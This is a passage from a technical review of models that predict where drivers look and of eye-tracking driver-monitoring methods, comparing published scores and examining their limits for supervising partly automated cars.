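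How much newer networks improve on the first ones depends on the measure. On the same data, the DR(eye)VE network had a divergence of 2.13 and the BDD-A network 1.61, both much worse than SCOUT's. But the DR(eye)VE network's correlation with the drivers' maps was 0.67, slightly better than the 0.63 of SCOUT with video alone.

### The case for task and route as inputs

A junction looks much the same on video whether the driver is about to turn left or go straight on, but where she looks depends on which she is about to do. Kotseruba reviewed behavioural studies and found that the driver's task had an overwhelming influence on gaze, while most prediction models linked gaze only to images of the scene.

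The full version of SCOUT therefore also takes labels for the general setting (weather, time of day and type of area), the current action (speed, acceleration and any turn or lane change), and the local situation (the next turn or lane change, the distance to the next junction and who has priority). The network turns the labels into queries and compares them with keys from the video, so that a "give way" label can give more weight to the features of the side road.

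People wrote many of these labels by hand, which is impractical in a car. *SCOUT+* (Kotseruba and Tsotsos, 2024) replaces them with a street map. It matches the car's GPS positions to the nearest roads, draws the roads as white lines on black, and cuts out a square reaching 100 metres from the car, turned so that the direction of travel points up. A small network extracts features from this picture and uses them as queries in the same way.

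The table compares the divergence of the three versions on DR(eye)VE (lower is better), using the best version of SCOUT+.

| Situation | Video only | Video and street map | Video and task labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| All frames | 1.07 | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| Keeping speed and lane | 0.81 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| Turning or changing lanes while changing speed | 1.99 | 1.86 | 1.62 |
| Giving way at traffic lights | 2.46 | 1.57 | 1.60 |
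| Giving way at junctions without lights | 3.11 | 2.56 | 2.09 |
| Having priority at roundabouts | 1.26 | 1.53 | 1.43 |

Overall, adding the map improves predictions almost as much as adding the labels, but only about half as much when drivers give way at junctions without lights, perhaps because a street map does not show who has priority. Both versions do worse than video alone at roundabouts where the driver has priority. Kotseruba and Tsotsos explain that the version with labels learned to always predict that drivers look at the edges of the road near junctions.

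The labelling method may inflate the results of the version with labels. When drivers gave way, Kotseruba and Tsotsos marked the start of the junction at the driver's first look along the intersecting road. If the priority label given to the network starts at the same moment, it reveals when the driver first looked that way. The street map does not have this problem, so its smaller gain is more reliable evidence.

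The evidence for route is weaker than the evidence for task. SCOUT+ has an optional route input, but it contains only the car's path over the frames the network has just received, not where the driver plans to go. Adding it to the map did not improve the divergence, which went from 0.95 to 0.97. The label for the next turn or lane change is closer to a planned route. SCOUT scored best (0.92) with the local-situation labels, which include this one, and 0.97 with the current-action labels. However, the two versions added their labels at different blocks of the encoder, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of knowing the next manoeuvre.

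A version of SCOUT+ that used only the map scored 1.14 on DR(eye)VE, better than the 1.21 of ViNet, which uses video. Kotseruba and Tsotsos suggest this is partly because nearly half the videos show rural roads or night driving with little traffic, so the shape of the road largely determines where drivers look. On BDD-A, which has more traffic, the map-only version did worse, scoring 1.57 against 1.01 for map and video together.

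Task information also helped much less on BDD-A. The divergence was 1.04 with video alone, 1.02 with labels and 1.01 with the map. Many of the ten-second clips end before a planned manoeuvre is complete, and the drivers in them were mostly reacting to something ahead. The gaze data also come from people watching the clips in a laboratory, who may not have known where the car was going.

### Producing a gaze map from noise

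Liu and colleagues took a different approach with DiffAttn, which uses diffusion, the method behind many image generators. In training, the program mixes the recorded gaze map *S* with random noise *ε*:

*S*ₜ = √*ᾱ* · *S* + √(1 − *ᾱ*) · *ε*

Here *ᾱ* falls towards 0 over 300 steps, so noise gradually replaces the map. Suppose *ᾱ* is 0.64, the map's value at one pixel is 0.5 and the noise there is −1. The mixed value is 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.6 × 1, or −0.2. The network receives the mixed map, the step number and features from the road image, and estimates the noise. If it correctly estimates −1, the program can recover the original value, since (−0.2 + 0.6) / 0.8 = 0.5.

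To predict gaze, DiffAttn starts with pure noise, since it has no recorded gaze map to work from. It removes some of the noise in each of 12 to 16 steps, guided by the road image, until a gaze map remains. It uses a single image, so it has no direct information about movement.

It also passes its coarsest image features through one layer of LLaMA 3.2, a language model, without taking in or producing any text. Liu and colleagues expect a layer trained on large amounts of text to help relate the parts of a scene to each other.

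DiffAttn had the lowest divergence on three of the four laboratory datasets used to compare it with 15 earlier models, but by very small margins. It scored 1.58 against 1.61 on DADA-2000, 0.24 against 0.25 on TrafficGaze (16 videos of city driving in China) and 0.40 against 0.41 on DrFixD-rainy (16 videos of driving in rain). On the fourth dataset, BDD-A, it scored 1.09, behind SCOUT+ at 1.04 and a model called SalM² at 1.08. SalM² has fewer than 100,000 adjustable parameters, compared with DiffAttn's 92 million.

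Liu and colleagues report that removing the language-model layer made predictions worse, although one of the five scores on DADA-2000, a version of AUC, stayed at 0.949. Letting the layer's weights change during training raised the divergence on BDD-A from 1.087 to 1.114.

Gradual refinement seems to matter little. A version trained with two denoising steps scored 1.586 on DADA-2000, against 1.582 with 16. Cutting the steps to two without retraining raised the divergence to 3.47, so the network has to be trained with the number of steps it will use. In principle, diffusion could produce several maps for the same scene, such as one for a driver turning left and another for a driver going straight. The tests score a single map per image, so they would not reveal this advantage.

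### Naming the object and giving a reason

A gaze map shows where a driver is probably looking, but not what she is looking at or why. Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Where, What, Why*, trained a model called LLada to predict all three. It combines an image encoder with Vicuna-7B, a seven-billion-parameter language model. LLada takes one road image and a written description of the situation, which can include the weather, the car's speed and manoeuvre, and who has priority. It generates text describing what the driver is looking at and why, along with a special token added to its vocabulary. A decoder combines the model's internal representation of this token with the image features to produce the gaze map.

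The team trained LLada on W³DA, which adds written descriptions to 69,980 frames from DR(eye)VE, Look Both Ways, BDD-A and DADA-2000. To avoid near-duplicates, they kept a frame only if the scene, the gaze map or the object the driver was looking at had changed enough since the last frame kept.

On the full test sets of the original datasets, LLada's divergence was 1.04 on DR(eye)VE, 1.16 on BDD-A and 1.82 on DADA-2000. The best earlier models in the comparison scored 1.35, 1.40 and 1.86, so LLada reduced the divergence by 23, 17 and 2 per cent. Zhou and colleagues report larger gains of 29.81, 20.69 and 5.49 per cent because they divide the difference by LLada's own score and, on DADA-2000, do not compare it with the strongest earlier model. FBLNet, an earlier model, still had a higher correlation than LLada on BDD-A (0.64 against 0.60) and DADA-2000 (0.50 against 0.48).

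LLada's written answers became much worse when the team trained it without the gaze map. Adding the "what" task to a model that produced only the map improved the map, and adding "why" improved it further. The team did not remove the description of the situation in these experiments. Most of the models LLada beat use only images, so part of its lead may come from being told the manoeuvre and who has priority, the kind of information that helped SCOUT.

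*From Scene to Object* points out that such models may correctly mention a pedestrian in their text while their gaze map spreads across the whole scene. Its model, DualGaze-VLM, instead draws one map for the scene and another for each object it names. To make training data, its designers gave a language model each W³DA road image with its gaze map and asked it to describe the objects at the map's bright spots. A segmentation program, SAM3, then outlined each object. The designers generally kept an outline only if the average gaze intensity inside it was above 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. They then used the part of the gaze map inside the outline as that object's map.

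To draw the map for a "black hatchback car", DualGaze-VLM queries the image features with its internal representation at the start of that description. A gate strengthens the features that matter for the description and weakens the others. To counteract centre bias in the scene map, part of the loss gives more weight to errors in places where drivers rarely look, up to 15 times the weight of errors in the place where they look most often.

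The strongest earlier model in most of the comparisons comes from *FSDAM* (2025) and learns from a few annotated examples. The table gives the divergence and the similarity. Similarity is the share of probability that two maps have in common and ranges from 0 to 1.

| Measure | Type of video | LLada | FSDAM | DualGaze-VLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divergence (lower is better) | Normal driving | 1.219 | 1.408 | 1.229 |
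| | Safety-critical | 1.230 | 1.222 | 1.106 |
| | Accident | 1.927 | 1.838 | 1.700 |
| Similarity (higher is better) | Normal driving | 0.436 | 0.467 | 0.468 |
| | Safety-critical | 0.420 | 0.467 | 0.550 |
| | Accident | 0.262 | 0.323 | 0.325 |

For the maps of single objects, the gate and the new training data made little difference unless combined. Similarity was 0.212 with neither, 0.217 with either one and 0.239 with both. Even with both, less than a quarter of the predicted map's probability overlaps with the human map of the object.

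The designers also showed 20 people real and generated gaze maps and asked which were human. The participants judged 88 per cent of the generated maps to be human, but only 56 per cent of the real ones. These figures would have been about equal if the two kinds had looked the same to them. The model's maps match what people think a driver's gaze looks like, but real gaze is less tidy.

### Where the written reasons come from

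In W³DA, the language model Qwen-VL-Max supplied the reasons for the drivers' gaze, not the drivers or the laboratory viewers. Zhou and colleagues gave the model each image with the gaze regions highlighted and asked how many regions there were, what they contained and why the driver was looking at them. Human experts then corrected the answers. They could remove an object that was not in the picture, but had no way of knowing what the driver had been thinking.

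The instructions also influenced the reasons. Each reason had to begin with "To" and consider the effect on upcoming driving decisions, so even an idle glance at a shop window would be given a driving-related purpose. For accident videos, the instructions could include the type of accident about to happen and its cause. Viewers did not know this when they looked, so some reasons may reflect hindsight.

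Zhou's team scored LLada's text by how closely its wording matched the corrected annotations. On BLEU, which counts matching words and phrases, LLada scored 0.44 in normal driving and GazeXplain, an earlier model, scored 0.31. LLada has therefore learned to explain gaze much as the annotators would. Its explanations could help an engineer see which objects the model picked out, but they are poor evidence of why a particular driver looked somewhere.

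### New datasets, rare events and speed

The main tests of DiffAttn, LLada and DualGaze-VLM all use datasets that also supplied training data. Liu's team trained DiffAttn separately for each dataset and adjusted some settings each time. The accident videos that *From Scene to Object* describes as an unknown domain come from DADA-2000, which contributed 19,854 of the 61,656 frames in the paper's dataset.

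Results from earlier networks give some idea of how much accuracy a model loses on unfamiliar data. In tests by Kotseruba and Tsotsos, the BDD-A network's average score on DR(eye)VE was 2.07 without training on that dataset and 1.61 after training, where lower is better. The difference was much larger when drivers gave way at junctions without lights, with scores of 6.96 and 4.28.

The results for rare events are mixed. *From Scene to Object* emphasises a 17.8 per cent gain in similarity over FSDAM, but this applies only to safety-critical videos. In accident videos the gain almost disappears (0.325 against 0.323), although divergence still improves by about 8 per cent. The categories also depend on the source of the video, not what happens in each frame. An accident video can include ordinary driving before anything goes wrong, so a good score in this category may not mean good predictions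 in the seconds before a crash. Scores for each manoeuvre, like those for SCOUT, would be a better test.

DiffAttn processes about eight images a second. A car at 110 km/h travels nearly four metres between images, but this rate is probably acceptable for judging attention over several seconds. Written answers take longer because language models produce them word by word. Object descriptions in W³DA average about five words, and reasons about 24. If a model wrote ten words a second, describing and explaining one object would take almost three seconds, during which the car would travel about 90 metres. DualGaze-VLM can draw its map of the whole scene before writing the text, because the token for that map comes at the start of its answer. A carmaker could use the map immediately and save the explanations for later analysis.

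### The missing input: the state of the automation

SCOUT, SCOUT+, DiffAttn, LLada and DualGaze-VLM do not take the automation's state as an input. Liu and colleagues give takeovers from automation as one reason to predict gaze, but DiffAttn receives only an image of the road, so its prediction would be the same whether the driver was steering or supervising a Level 2 system.

Telling these models whether the car is steering itself would take only a small technical change. SCOUT already takes labels, and one more could record this. LLada accepts free text, so a user could write that lane centring was on. But LLada's training data contain no recordings of drivers supervising automation, so any effect of that sentence on the gaze map would come from the language model's general knowledge, not from data on where such drivers look.

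Automation would also change what the task labels mean. SCOUT's label for the next manoeuvre describes what the driver is about to do. When the automation chooses the manoeuvre, a network given this label would predict mirror checks from a supervising driver who might not yet know that the car is about to move over.

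## Learning what attentive drivers look for in a developing crash

The networks that predict gaze from road video learn to reproduce recorded gaze maps, but they don't model what drivers gain by looking. Jokinen's touchscreen model does, but with rewards chosen by hand. Inverse reinforcement learning estimates the rewards from records of what people did. It searches for a reward function (a score for each situation or action) that would make their behaviour sensible. If attentive people often look at brake lights and rarely at billboards, the method gives brake lights a higher reward than billboards.

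Baee and colleagues applied this method to people watching rear-end crashes develop. They released a first version in 2019 and a fuller model, MEDIRL (maximum entropy deep inverse reinforcement learning), in 2021.

### Working back from looks to rewards

More than one reward function can explain the same behaviour. If every look earned zero, for example, any sequence of looks would be as sensible as any other. Maximum-entropy methods prefer the probability distribution that fits the recordings while assuming as little as possible beyond them. The probability of a path, here a sequence of eye movements, then depends on its total reward *R*:

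*p*(path) = exp[*R*(path)] / Σ exp[*R*(path′)]

The sum runs over all the paths the eyes could take. In the simplest case, each path is a single eye movement. Suppose a driver behind a van could look next at its brake lights, at a lane marking or at a billboard, with invented rewards of 1.5, 0.5 and −1. The exponentials of these rewards are 4.48, 1.65 and 0.37, which add up to 6.50, so the probability that the driver looks next at the brake lights is 4.48 / 6.50, or 69 per cent.

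During training, the program raises the reward for a look that people made more often than it predicted, and lowers the reward for a look they made less often. In the table, each reward changes by the recorded share minus the predicted share.

| Next look | Reward | Predicted | Recorded | New reward | New prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake lights | 1.5 | 69% | 80% | 1.61 | 73% |
| Lane marking | 0.5 | 25% | 15% | 0.40 | 22% |
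| Billboard | −1 | 6% | 5% | −1.01 | 5% |

After enough of these updates, the predictions match the recordings. The method does not assume that people always choose the best place to look, so it can handle an occasional glance at a billboard. Only the differences between the rewards matter, because adding 10 to all three would leave every probability unchanged.

The rewards along a longer path add up. In this example, looking at the lane marking and then the brake lights earns 2, and so does the reverse order. A model can predict which comes first only if its rewards change with what the driver has already seen.

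### The 2019 version and driving experience

Baee and colleagues wanted the first version to support takeover. They suggested that a car could use a model of attentive gaze to monitor its driver continuously and help decide when to intervene, for example with a takeover alarm. Their model covered the time from when the brake lights first appeared to one second before the crash.

The reward was a weighted sum of a few features, mainly how long the viewer took to find the brake lights and whether the viewer was looking at them. The team learned these rewards from the participants it classed as fully attentive, and compared newer drivers with experienced ones. Of the 20 people in the study, 11 had been driving for less than three years and nine for more than ten.

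Among the fully attentive viewers, experienced drivers found the brake lights sooner and looked at them for longer. They then looked at other things and returned to the lights only now and then, while novices returned more often for shorter looks. The weights reflect this difference:

| Feature | Novice | Experienced |
|---|---|---|
| Delay in finding the brake lights | −0.576 | −0.754 |
| Gaze on the brake lights | 0.682 | 0.410 |

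The weight on delay is 1.8 times the weight on looking at the lights for experienced drivers, and 0.8 times for novices. A simulated viewer with the experienced drivers' weights therefore has a stronger incentive to find the lights early and a weaker incentive to keep looking at them.

This is weak evidence about experience in general. The experienced drivers were probably older too, so age could explain part of the difference. The team also used fixation duration to sort people by attentiveness, which may have affected the differences in duration it later measured.

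*Eyes on the Road* (2026), a much later study of gaze in Indian city traffic, also found that experience mainly changes the timing of attention rather than its total amount. But in this study, novices had longer and less frequent periods of unbroken attention in central vision than experienced drivers did. Both results may be right, since brake lights just before a crash demand a different kind of looking from ordinary traffic. Baee's team could not compare novices with experienced drivers in the 2021 data, because it had recruited only people with at least three years' driving experience.

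### How MEDIRL represents the scene

MEDIRL replaces the weighted sum with a neural network, which can learn that a feature matters only in combination with others. It also represents the difference between sharp central vision and blurred peripheral vision. The program starts with a blurred version of the frame. When a viewer fixates somewhere, it replaces the blurred features in a small patch around that point, about 1 degree across, with sharp ones:

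new view = *E* × sharp features + (1 − *E*) × old view

*E* is 1 inside the patch and 0 everywhere else. After three fixations in one frame, the view has three sharp patches, so the reward for the next fixation can depend on where the viewer has already looked.

As printed, the formula updates only the current patch when the video moves to the next frame, so the blurred surroundings stay unchanged until a fixation lands on them. If a van started to brake at the edge of the view, the model would not register the change until it fixated there, although people are good at noticing motion in peripheral vision. This may be an error in the printed formula, and the team's released code would show whether it is.

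The network also uses features that describe the traffic:

- Other programs outline the vehicles and other objects in the frame, including the lead vehicle, and mark the lines on either side of the car's lane.
- To find brake lights, the program looks for pixels that are unusually bright compared with the rest of the vehicle.
- A depth map strengthens the features of nearby objects. It multiplies each feature by 1 + 1.2*D*, where *D* is the depth map's value. A feature of 1 becomes 1.96 where *D* is 0.8, but only 1.12 where it is 0.1.
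- A label gives the driving task, which is lane-keeping, merging or braking, and a further input gives the car's speed.

### Choosing the next fixation

MEDIRL divides the frame into a grid of patches, each the size of the lead vehicle at its farthest point. The model gives each patch a probability of being the next fixation, and the centre of the chosen patch becomes the new gaze point. Each move is classed as one of seven actions: left, right, up, down, inward, outward or stay. The actions specify only direction, so the gaze can jump any distance.

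In each round of training, the reward network scores the possible fixations. The program predicts how a viewer with those rewards would move their eyes, compares the prediction with the recorded sequences, and adjusts the network to make the recorded sequences more probable. The correction is the same as in the table of three looks, except that it changes the weights of a network instead of three separate numbers.

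Two of the team's choices limit what the model can predict. To save computation, the team removed patches that had received fewer than five visits, so the model can't predict some of the rarest looks. The team also made the model less likely to return to a place it had just inspected, which is called inhibition of return. This is useful in a still picture, where a second look reveals little, but a driver following a van has good reason to look back at it every second or two, because it may have started to brake.

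### Scores by driving task

The table gives MEDIRL's correlation with human gaze maps, with the divergence in brackets, when the team trained it on EyeCar, the laboratory dataset of 21 crash videos. For the test on EyeCar itself, the team left out one video at a time.

| Tested on | Lane-keeping | Merging | Braking |
|---|---|---|---|
| EyeCar | 0.85 (0.92) | 0.83 (1.58) | 0.79 (1.29) |
| DR(eye)VE | 0.91 (0.70) | 0.88 (0.89) | 0.88 (0.81) |
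| BDD-A | 0.94 (0.82) | 0.92 (0.87) | 0.96 (0.86) |
| DADA-2000 | 0.93 (0.92) | 0.77 (1.06) | 0.85 (0.99) |

In eight of nine comparisons, the correlation was higher on another dataset than on EyeCar. This is surprisingly good, since models usually do worse on unfamiliar data.

When trained on BDD-A, MEDIRL did worse on the unfamiliar dataset, as is more usual. Its correlation in merging scenes was 0.82 on BDD-A and 0.58 on EyeCar. EyeCar may be a harder test, perhaps because its scenes contain more traffic, but that would not explain why MEDIRL predicted gaze in BDD-A's merging scenes better after training on 21 crash videos (0.92) than after training on BDD-A. Until someone explains this, the drop to 0.58 is the safer guide to how the model would perform in a new setting.

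Bad weather also reduced MEDIRL's accuracy, though less than it reduced that of TASED-Net, a general network for predicting where people look in videos. On foggy BDD-A videos, MEDIRL had a correlation of 0.72, compared with 0.64 for TASED-Net.

### How much the driving task helps

The team also ran ablation tests, removing inputs one at a time or in groups to see which ones mattered. In one comparison, adding the driving task to otherwise equal inputs raised the correlation on EyeCar from 0.33 to 0.70. Overall, the outlines of vehicles and other objects mattered most, and speed had little effect.

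The exact sizes of these effects are uncertain because the full model's correlation on EyeCar is 0.74 in the main ablation table but 0.84 in the supplement. The higher figure is hard to reconcile with the correlation of 0.58 in merging scenes, because the other two tasks would have to average 0.97 if all three counted equally.

The gain from the task label is also much larger than the one Kotseruba and Tsotsos found on BDD-A, where task labels barely improved SCOUT's predictions. This may be partly because the labels carry different information. In a video of a developing rear-end crash, "braking" almost implies that the vehicle ahead has slowed down, and so that its brake lights are worth looking at.

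This would be a problem in a Level 2 car. If the car's sensors miss the braking van, the automation does not brake, and nothing in the car can supply the label "braking". The model would then lose one of its most useful inputs exactly when the driver has to notice the hazard alone.

### From attentive viewers to drivers taking over

Nobody in these experiments took over from automation. In 2019 the team asked participants to imagine themselves in a semi-autonomous car, watching for signs of danger so that they could respond. The 2021 participants had only dummy controls. Baee and colleagues wrote in 2019 that finding the hazard early can often prevent a collision, but their experiment could not test this because each recorded incident unfolded the same way however quickly a viewer spotted the brake lights.

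The participants also had little opportunity to be inattentive, because they knew they were watching for hazards and had nothing else to do. The team then excluded sequences in which more than 40 per cent of the gaze was on irrelevant objects or which had too many abnormal eye measurements. Twenty people watching 21 videos would give 420 sequences, and 416 remained in EyeCar after these exclusions. The instructions and setting had probably already produced the attentive gaze the team wanted.

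MEDIRL therefore predicts where a person who is concentrating on the road and expecting trouble will look as a rear-end crash develops, but not where a supervising driver will look after 40 uneventful minutes, or whether she will be looking at the road at all.

Its predictions are more useful for judging where the driver should look, since attentive viewers are a better standard than drivers in general. But that standard covers only some hazards. Kotseruba and Tsotsos point out that a system cannot warn a driver who fails to look both ways at a junction if its model of attention does not include that check. A model trained on rear-end crashes has had few examples of that check to learn from.

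Recordings of real emergencies would provide a stronger test. *Driver Gaze Fixation and Pattern Analysis in Safety Critical Events* (Bhagat, Jain and Sarkar) uses naturalistic data to match drivers' gaze to vehicles and other road users outside. The drivers were in the car when the danger arose, had not been told to expect it, and had to deal with it as well as see it.

### Predicting eye movements over time

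MEDIRL's scores are now dated. In 2025, Zhou and colleagues listed inverse reinforcement learning among the approaches others had explored before theirs. Some newer work has moved from gaze maps to scanpaths, which *Forecasting 3D Scanpaths in Egocentric Video* (2026) describes as ordered fixations with durations. *Infinite Gaze Generation for Videos with Autoregressive Diffusion* (2026) notes that maps lose this order and timing. MEDIRL can choose fixations one after another, but its scores for each driving task measured only how well its maps matched human ones.

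In *From Gaze to Movement*, Huang, Lin and colleagues (2025) recorded people who did take over. Sixty participants faced 12 emergencies in a driving simulator, including an accident ahead, roadworks and a conflict at a junction. The resulting dataset, DATAD, has about 600,000 frames.

The team's model, PILOT, uses readable rules in place of a reward function. At each step, the gaze stays on the current object or moves to the next one on the left or right. The program searches for combinations of conditions, such as "the vehicle on the left is faster than mine", that best explain when a person's gaze moved. It then adjusts the threshold *x*₀ and steepness *k* of each condition:

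*f*(*x*) = 1 / (1 + exp[−*k*(*x* − *x*₀)])

According to one participant's rule, the gaze moves left if it was previously still, the vehicle being watched is turning left, and the participant is braking. For braking, *x*₀ is 1.035 and *k* is 38.272, where 1 is a fully pressed pedal. The braking condition reaches only 0.21 at full braking and falls to 0.006 with the pedal 90 per cent pressed. In practice, the rule therefore applies only when the participant is braking almost as hard as possible, which is clear only from the numbers.

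On average, 89 per cent of PILOT's predicted points fell in the area where the driver was looking, compared with 82 per cent for SalM², the best of the gaze-map models by this measure. PILOT also had information those models lacked, including the pedal positions and the speeds of surrounding vehicles. Huang and colleagues fitted its rules to each participant separately, so a carmaker would need recordings of a new driver before it could use the model. PILOT's simulated gaze can move only left or right, so it cannot represent a look down at a screen.

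In *Beyond Scanpaths*, Palmer, Palasek and Abdelkawy (2026) simulate continuous eye movement. They found only one earlier model of fixation sequences in driving, which also used inverse reinforcement learning but did not predict how long fixations last. Their model, ART, uses the last second of gaze and traffic to assign a probability of attracting the next gaze point to each vehicle, person, traffic light and stop sign, to the road, and to the current gaze position. It then draws a point at random from these probabilities, adds it to the gaze record and repeats this 20 times a second.

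The team trained and tested the model using recordings of 30 drivers, who watched one-minute videos from Belgium and pressed a key when they saw a hazard developing. The table compares the simulated gaze with the drivers' gaze. The last column is the average correlation over time between each gaze sequence and the human sequence most like it.

| Source of gaze | Average fixation (seconds) | Fixations per second | Time to first look at a hazard (seconds) | Correlation |
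|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.44 | 1.61 | 0.41 | 0.46 |
| ART | 0.41 | 1.64 | 0.59 | 0.22 |
| ViNet | 0.12 | 0.07 | 2.90 | 0.23 |
| SCOUT | 0.12 | 0.05 | 3.62 | 0.22 |

ART's gaze moves much more like a person's than ViNet's or SCOUT's does, but the comparison puts those two models at a disadvantage because they produce only maps. To turn the maps into sequences, Palmer and colleagues drew a separate random point for every frame, which makes the gaze jump around and leaves few fixations. On correlation over time, ART did no better than the other two models and only about half as well as another person. It reproduces the rhythm of human gaze better than it predicts where someone will look at a given moment.

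Such forecasts have a more immediate use in filling gaps in eye tracking, because an in-car camera can lose sight of the eyes when a driver turns to check a mirror. *Context-Aware Causal Gaze Forecasting for Human-Vehicle Interaction During In-Cabin Tracking Dropouts* (2026) describes a model that estimates gaze during these gaps, using only information available up to that moment. Drivers in the study wore eye-tracking glasses while a dashboard tracker recorded them, so the glasses could show where they looked after the dashboard tracker had failed. In one example, the estimate was 3.7 degrees off half a second into a gap, which is about the width of a car at 30 metres.

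## Deciding from gaze whether a driver is inattentive

A driver monitoring system judges attention from pictures of the driver's face in three steps. It estimates the direction of gaze, matches that direction to a place or an object, and applies a rule to decide whether the driver is paying enough attention. Errors in one step carry over into the next, so even a sensible rule can produce a bad warning.

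### Estimating gaze direction from the driver's face

*SGAP-Gaze* (Sharma and Chakraborty, 2026) describes a system that first finds the face, eyes and irises in a dashboard camera image. Neural networks then extract features from the face and each eye, giving most weight to the area around the iris, and the system combines these features to calculate gaze direction. On six drivers from Look Both Ways who were not in its training data, its average error was 6.04°, slightly lower than the 6.18° of an earlier model, GazePTR.

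At 50 metres, this 6.04° error amounts to 5.3 metres, about one and a half motorway lanes. A car 1.8 metres wide spans about 2° at that distance. On a screen 70 centimetres from the driver's eyes, the same error is about 7 centimetres. The estimate is therefore usually good enough to tell whether the driver is looking at the centre screen or the windscreen, but not which of two distant cars the driver is looking at.

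The full version of SGAP-Gaze also uses the road image, which it divides into a 14 by 14 grid. It weights each cell by how well the cell fits the driver's face, then takes the weighted average of the cells' positions as the gaze point. On UD-FSG, the dataset from Kanpur, this reduced the average error from 105 to 96 pixels in an image 1,280 pixels wide.

An average of this kind pulls uncertain estimates towards the middle. If the system gives similar weight to a cell at the left edge and one in the centre, it places the gaze point between them, where the driver may not be looking. Looks towards the edges are also rare in the training data. When the researchers divided the image into seven vertical strips, the average error was 83 pixels in the central strip but 328 and 353 in the outermost ones. Each strip is about 183 pixels wide, so the estimate for a look at a side road could be off by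 almost two strips.

The road image may also lead the system to predict gaze from the scene instead of measuring it from the face. When the face does not show clearly where the driver is looking, a network that has learned where drivers usually look can favour a nearby vehicle over an empty verge. This lowers the average error, but a monitor has to detect drivers who are looking somewhere unusual.

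Blurred images, poor light, reflections and blinks can hide the irises. SGAP-Gaze then relies mainly on the direction of the head, which reveals little about a glance made with the eyes alone. Accuracy can also fall when the camera or the people change. In *Driver Gaze Target Identification via Gaze Estimation and Structured Driving Scene Understanding*, Cao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested their gaze model on Gaze360, a general dataset recorded outside cars. The model's average error was 10.5° after training on Gaze360 and 15.6° after training on another dataset.

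Monitors in real cars have similar difficulties. *Improving Methods to Measure Attentiveness through Driver Monitoring* (Miller, Herbers and colleagues, 2022) compared the output of monitors from General Motors field tests with a frame-by-frame review of 2,082 ten-second video clips. The monitors did fairly well when drivers looked ahead. They were less reliable at telling glances that help with driving, such as mirror checks, from other glances away from the road. In the clips with the most disagreement, the steering wheel blocked the camera during turns in 33 per cent, and the driver's arms or hands probably interfered in 28 per cent. Where posture did not explain the error, more than half of the drivers wore glasses or sunglasses.

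### Matching gaze to an object

The simplest way to identify what a driver is looking at is to check which object's box contains the estimated gaze point. Sharma and colleagues labelled UD-FSG in much the same way, using true gaze points. They compared this method, using gaze points from SGAP-Gaze, with their own model, TransGaze-Object, which receives the driver's face and the position and size of every detected object, then chooses one of the objects or the background. TransGaze-Object was right in 59 per cent of test frames, and the box method in 51 per cent.

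The team left out many background frames to balance the data. Background made up a third of the test frames, but 62 per cent of the full dataset. The published error counts allow a recalculation for the original mix, assuming that the omitted frames resemble the ones the team kept:

| What the driver was looking at | TransGaze-Object correct | Gaze point and boxes correct |
|---|---|---|
| A traffic object | 58.5% | 40.9% |
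| Background | 61.4% | 71.7% |
| Original mix of the two | 60.3% | 60.0% |

In the original mix, the overall advantage almost disappears, and a program that always predicted "background" would be right 62 per cent of the time. TransGaze-Object is still better for checking whether a driver has looked at a particular vehicle, because it recognises far more of the looks at objects.

Cao and colleagues use the outline of each object and region instead of a box. An object whose edge is *d* pixels from the gaze point gets a score of exp(−*d*/*τ*), where *τ* was 34 pixels in their test on real roads. The system then weights each score for how much attention drivers usually give that type of object (1.5 for people, 1.4 for cars, 1.0 for the road and 0.5 for the sky). The weights matter most when several objects are about equally close to the gaze point.

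Suppose the estimated gaze point falls on the road, 10 pixels from a pedestrian. The road scores 1 and the pedestrian scores exp(−10/34), or 0.75. Because the scores are close, the weight applies almost in full and raises the pedestrian's score to about 1.1, so the system reports that the driver is looking at the pedestrian. This weighting corrects many small errors in gaze estimation, but it also records a driver as looking at the pedestrian when she was looking at the empty road beside him. In a safety system, that mistake could suppress a warning she needed.

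In the laboratory, the method correctly identified 96 per cent of targets when participants looked at highlighted objects in still pictures a metre away, just after the researchers had calibrated the system for them. On Look Both Ways, it was right for 80 per cent of looks at cars, people, bicycles, signs and traffic lights together, but for only 47 per cent of looks at traffic lights. To get these results, the team calibrated the system separately for each recording, using the true gaze points from 30 per cent of its frames, spread evenly throughout. A carmaker could not count on having such data. Across all the frames scored, the method was right 84.8 per cent of the time, less often than if it had always answered "road" (86.4 per cent).

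### Limits on a single glance

The simplest rule for judging attention is a time limit on each glance away from the road. Monk, Ayala and colleagues (2026), in *Visual and Cognitive Demands of a Large Language Model-Powered In-vehicle Conversational Agent*, trace the usual limit of two seconds to guidelines from the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) and an association of carmakers. These guidelines, which are for designers of in-car displays, also limit the total time a task may take a driver's eyes off the road, to 12 seconds in NHTSA's version and 20 in the carmakers'.

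The crash evidence comes from the 100-Car Naturalistic Driving Study. As Miller and colleagues report, a 2006 analysis by Klauer and colleagues found that glances totalling more than two seconds off the road at least doubled the risk of a crash or near-crash. Two glances of 1.2 seconds each exceed this total, although neither is longer than two seconds, so the finding supports a limit on recent time away from the road at least as well as a limit on single glances.

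Monk and colleagues note that research has not directly linked crash risk to the total time a driver looks away from the road during a task. This is plausible, since 12 seconds spread over a five-minute conversation leaves plenty of time to watch the road.

Danger also does not begin suddenly at two seconds. A car at 110 km/h travels 58 metres in 1.9 seconds and 61 metres in two, and the difference usually matters less than what the traffic does in the meantime. The driver in the motorway example looked at her screen for exactly two seconds, so a warning at the limit would have come as she was already looking up, about a second after the brake lights came on.

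### The AttenD buffer

AttenD, an algorithm from the Swedish National Road and Transport Research Institute, accounts for repeated short glances away from the road as well as long ones. *Issues related to the driver distraction detection algorithm AttenD* (Kircher and Ahlström, 2009) describes its central idea as a buffer that drains when the driver looks away and refills when she looks back. NHTSA interprets the buffer as how much information the driver has about the road.

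*Comparison of Two Eye-Gaze Based Real-Time Driver Distraction Detection Algorithms* (Kircher, Ahlstrom and Kircher, 2009) describes AttenD's buffer, which holds at most two seconds. When the driver looks through the windows within a circle 90° wide, the buffer starts to refill after 0.1 seconds, which gives her eyes and mind time to readjust to the road. Looking at the mirrors or speedometer does not drain it for the first second. AttenD classes the driver as distracted when the buffer reaches zero, but warns her only if the car is going faster than 50 km/h and she is not indicating, braking or steering sharply.

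Suppose a driver with a full buffer looks at a screen for 1.2 seconds, at the road for 0.5 seconds, and at the screen for another 1.2 seconds. If the buffer drains and refills at a rate of one second per second, it changes as follows:

| Time | Driver's gaze | Buffer at the end |
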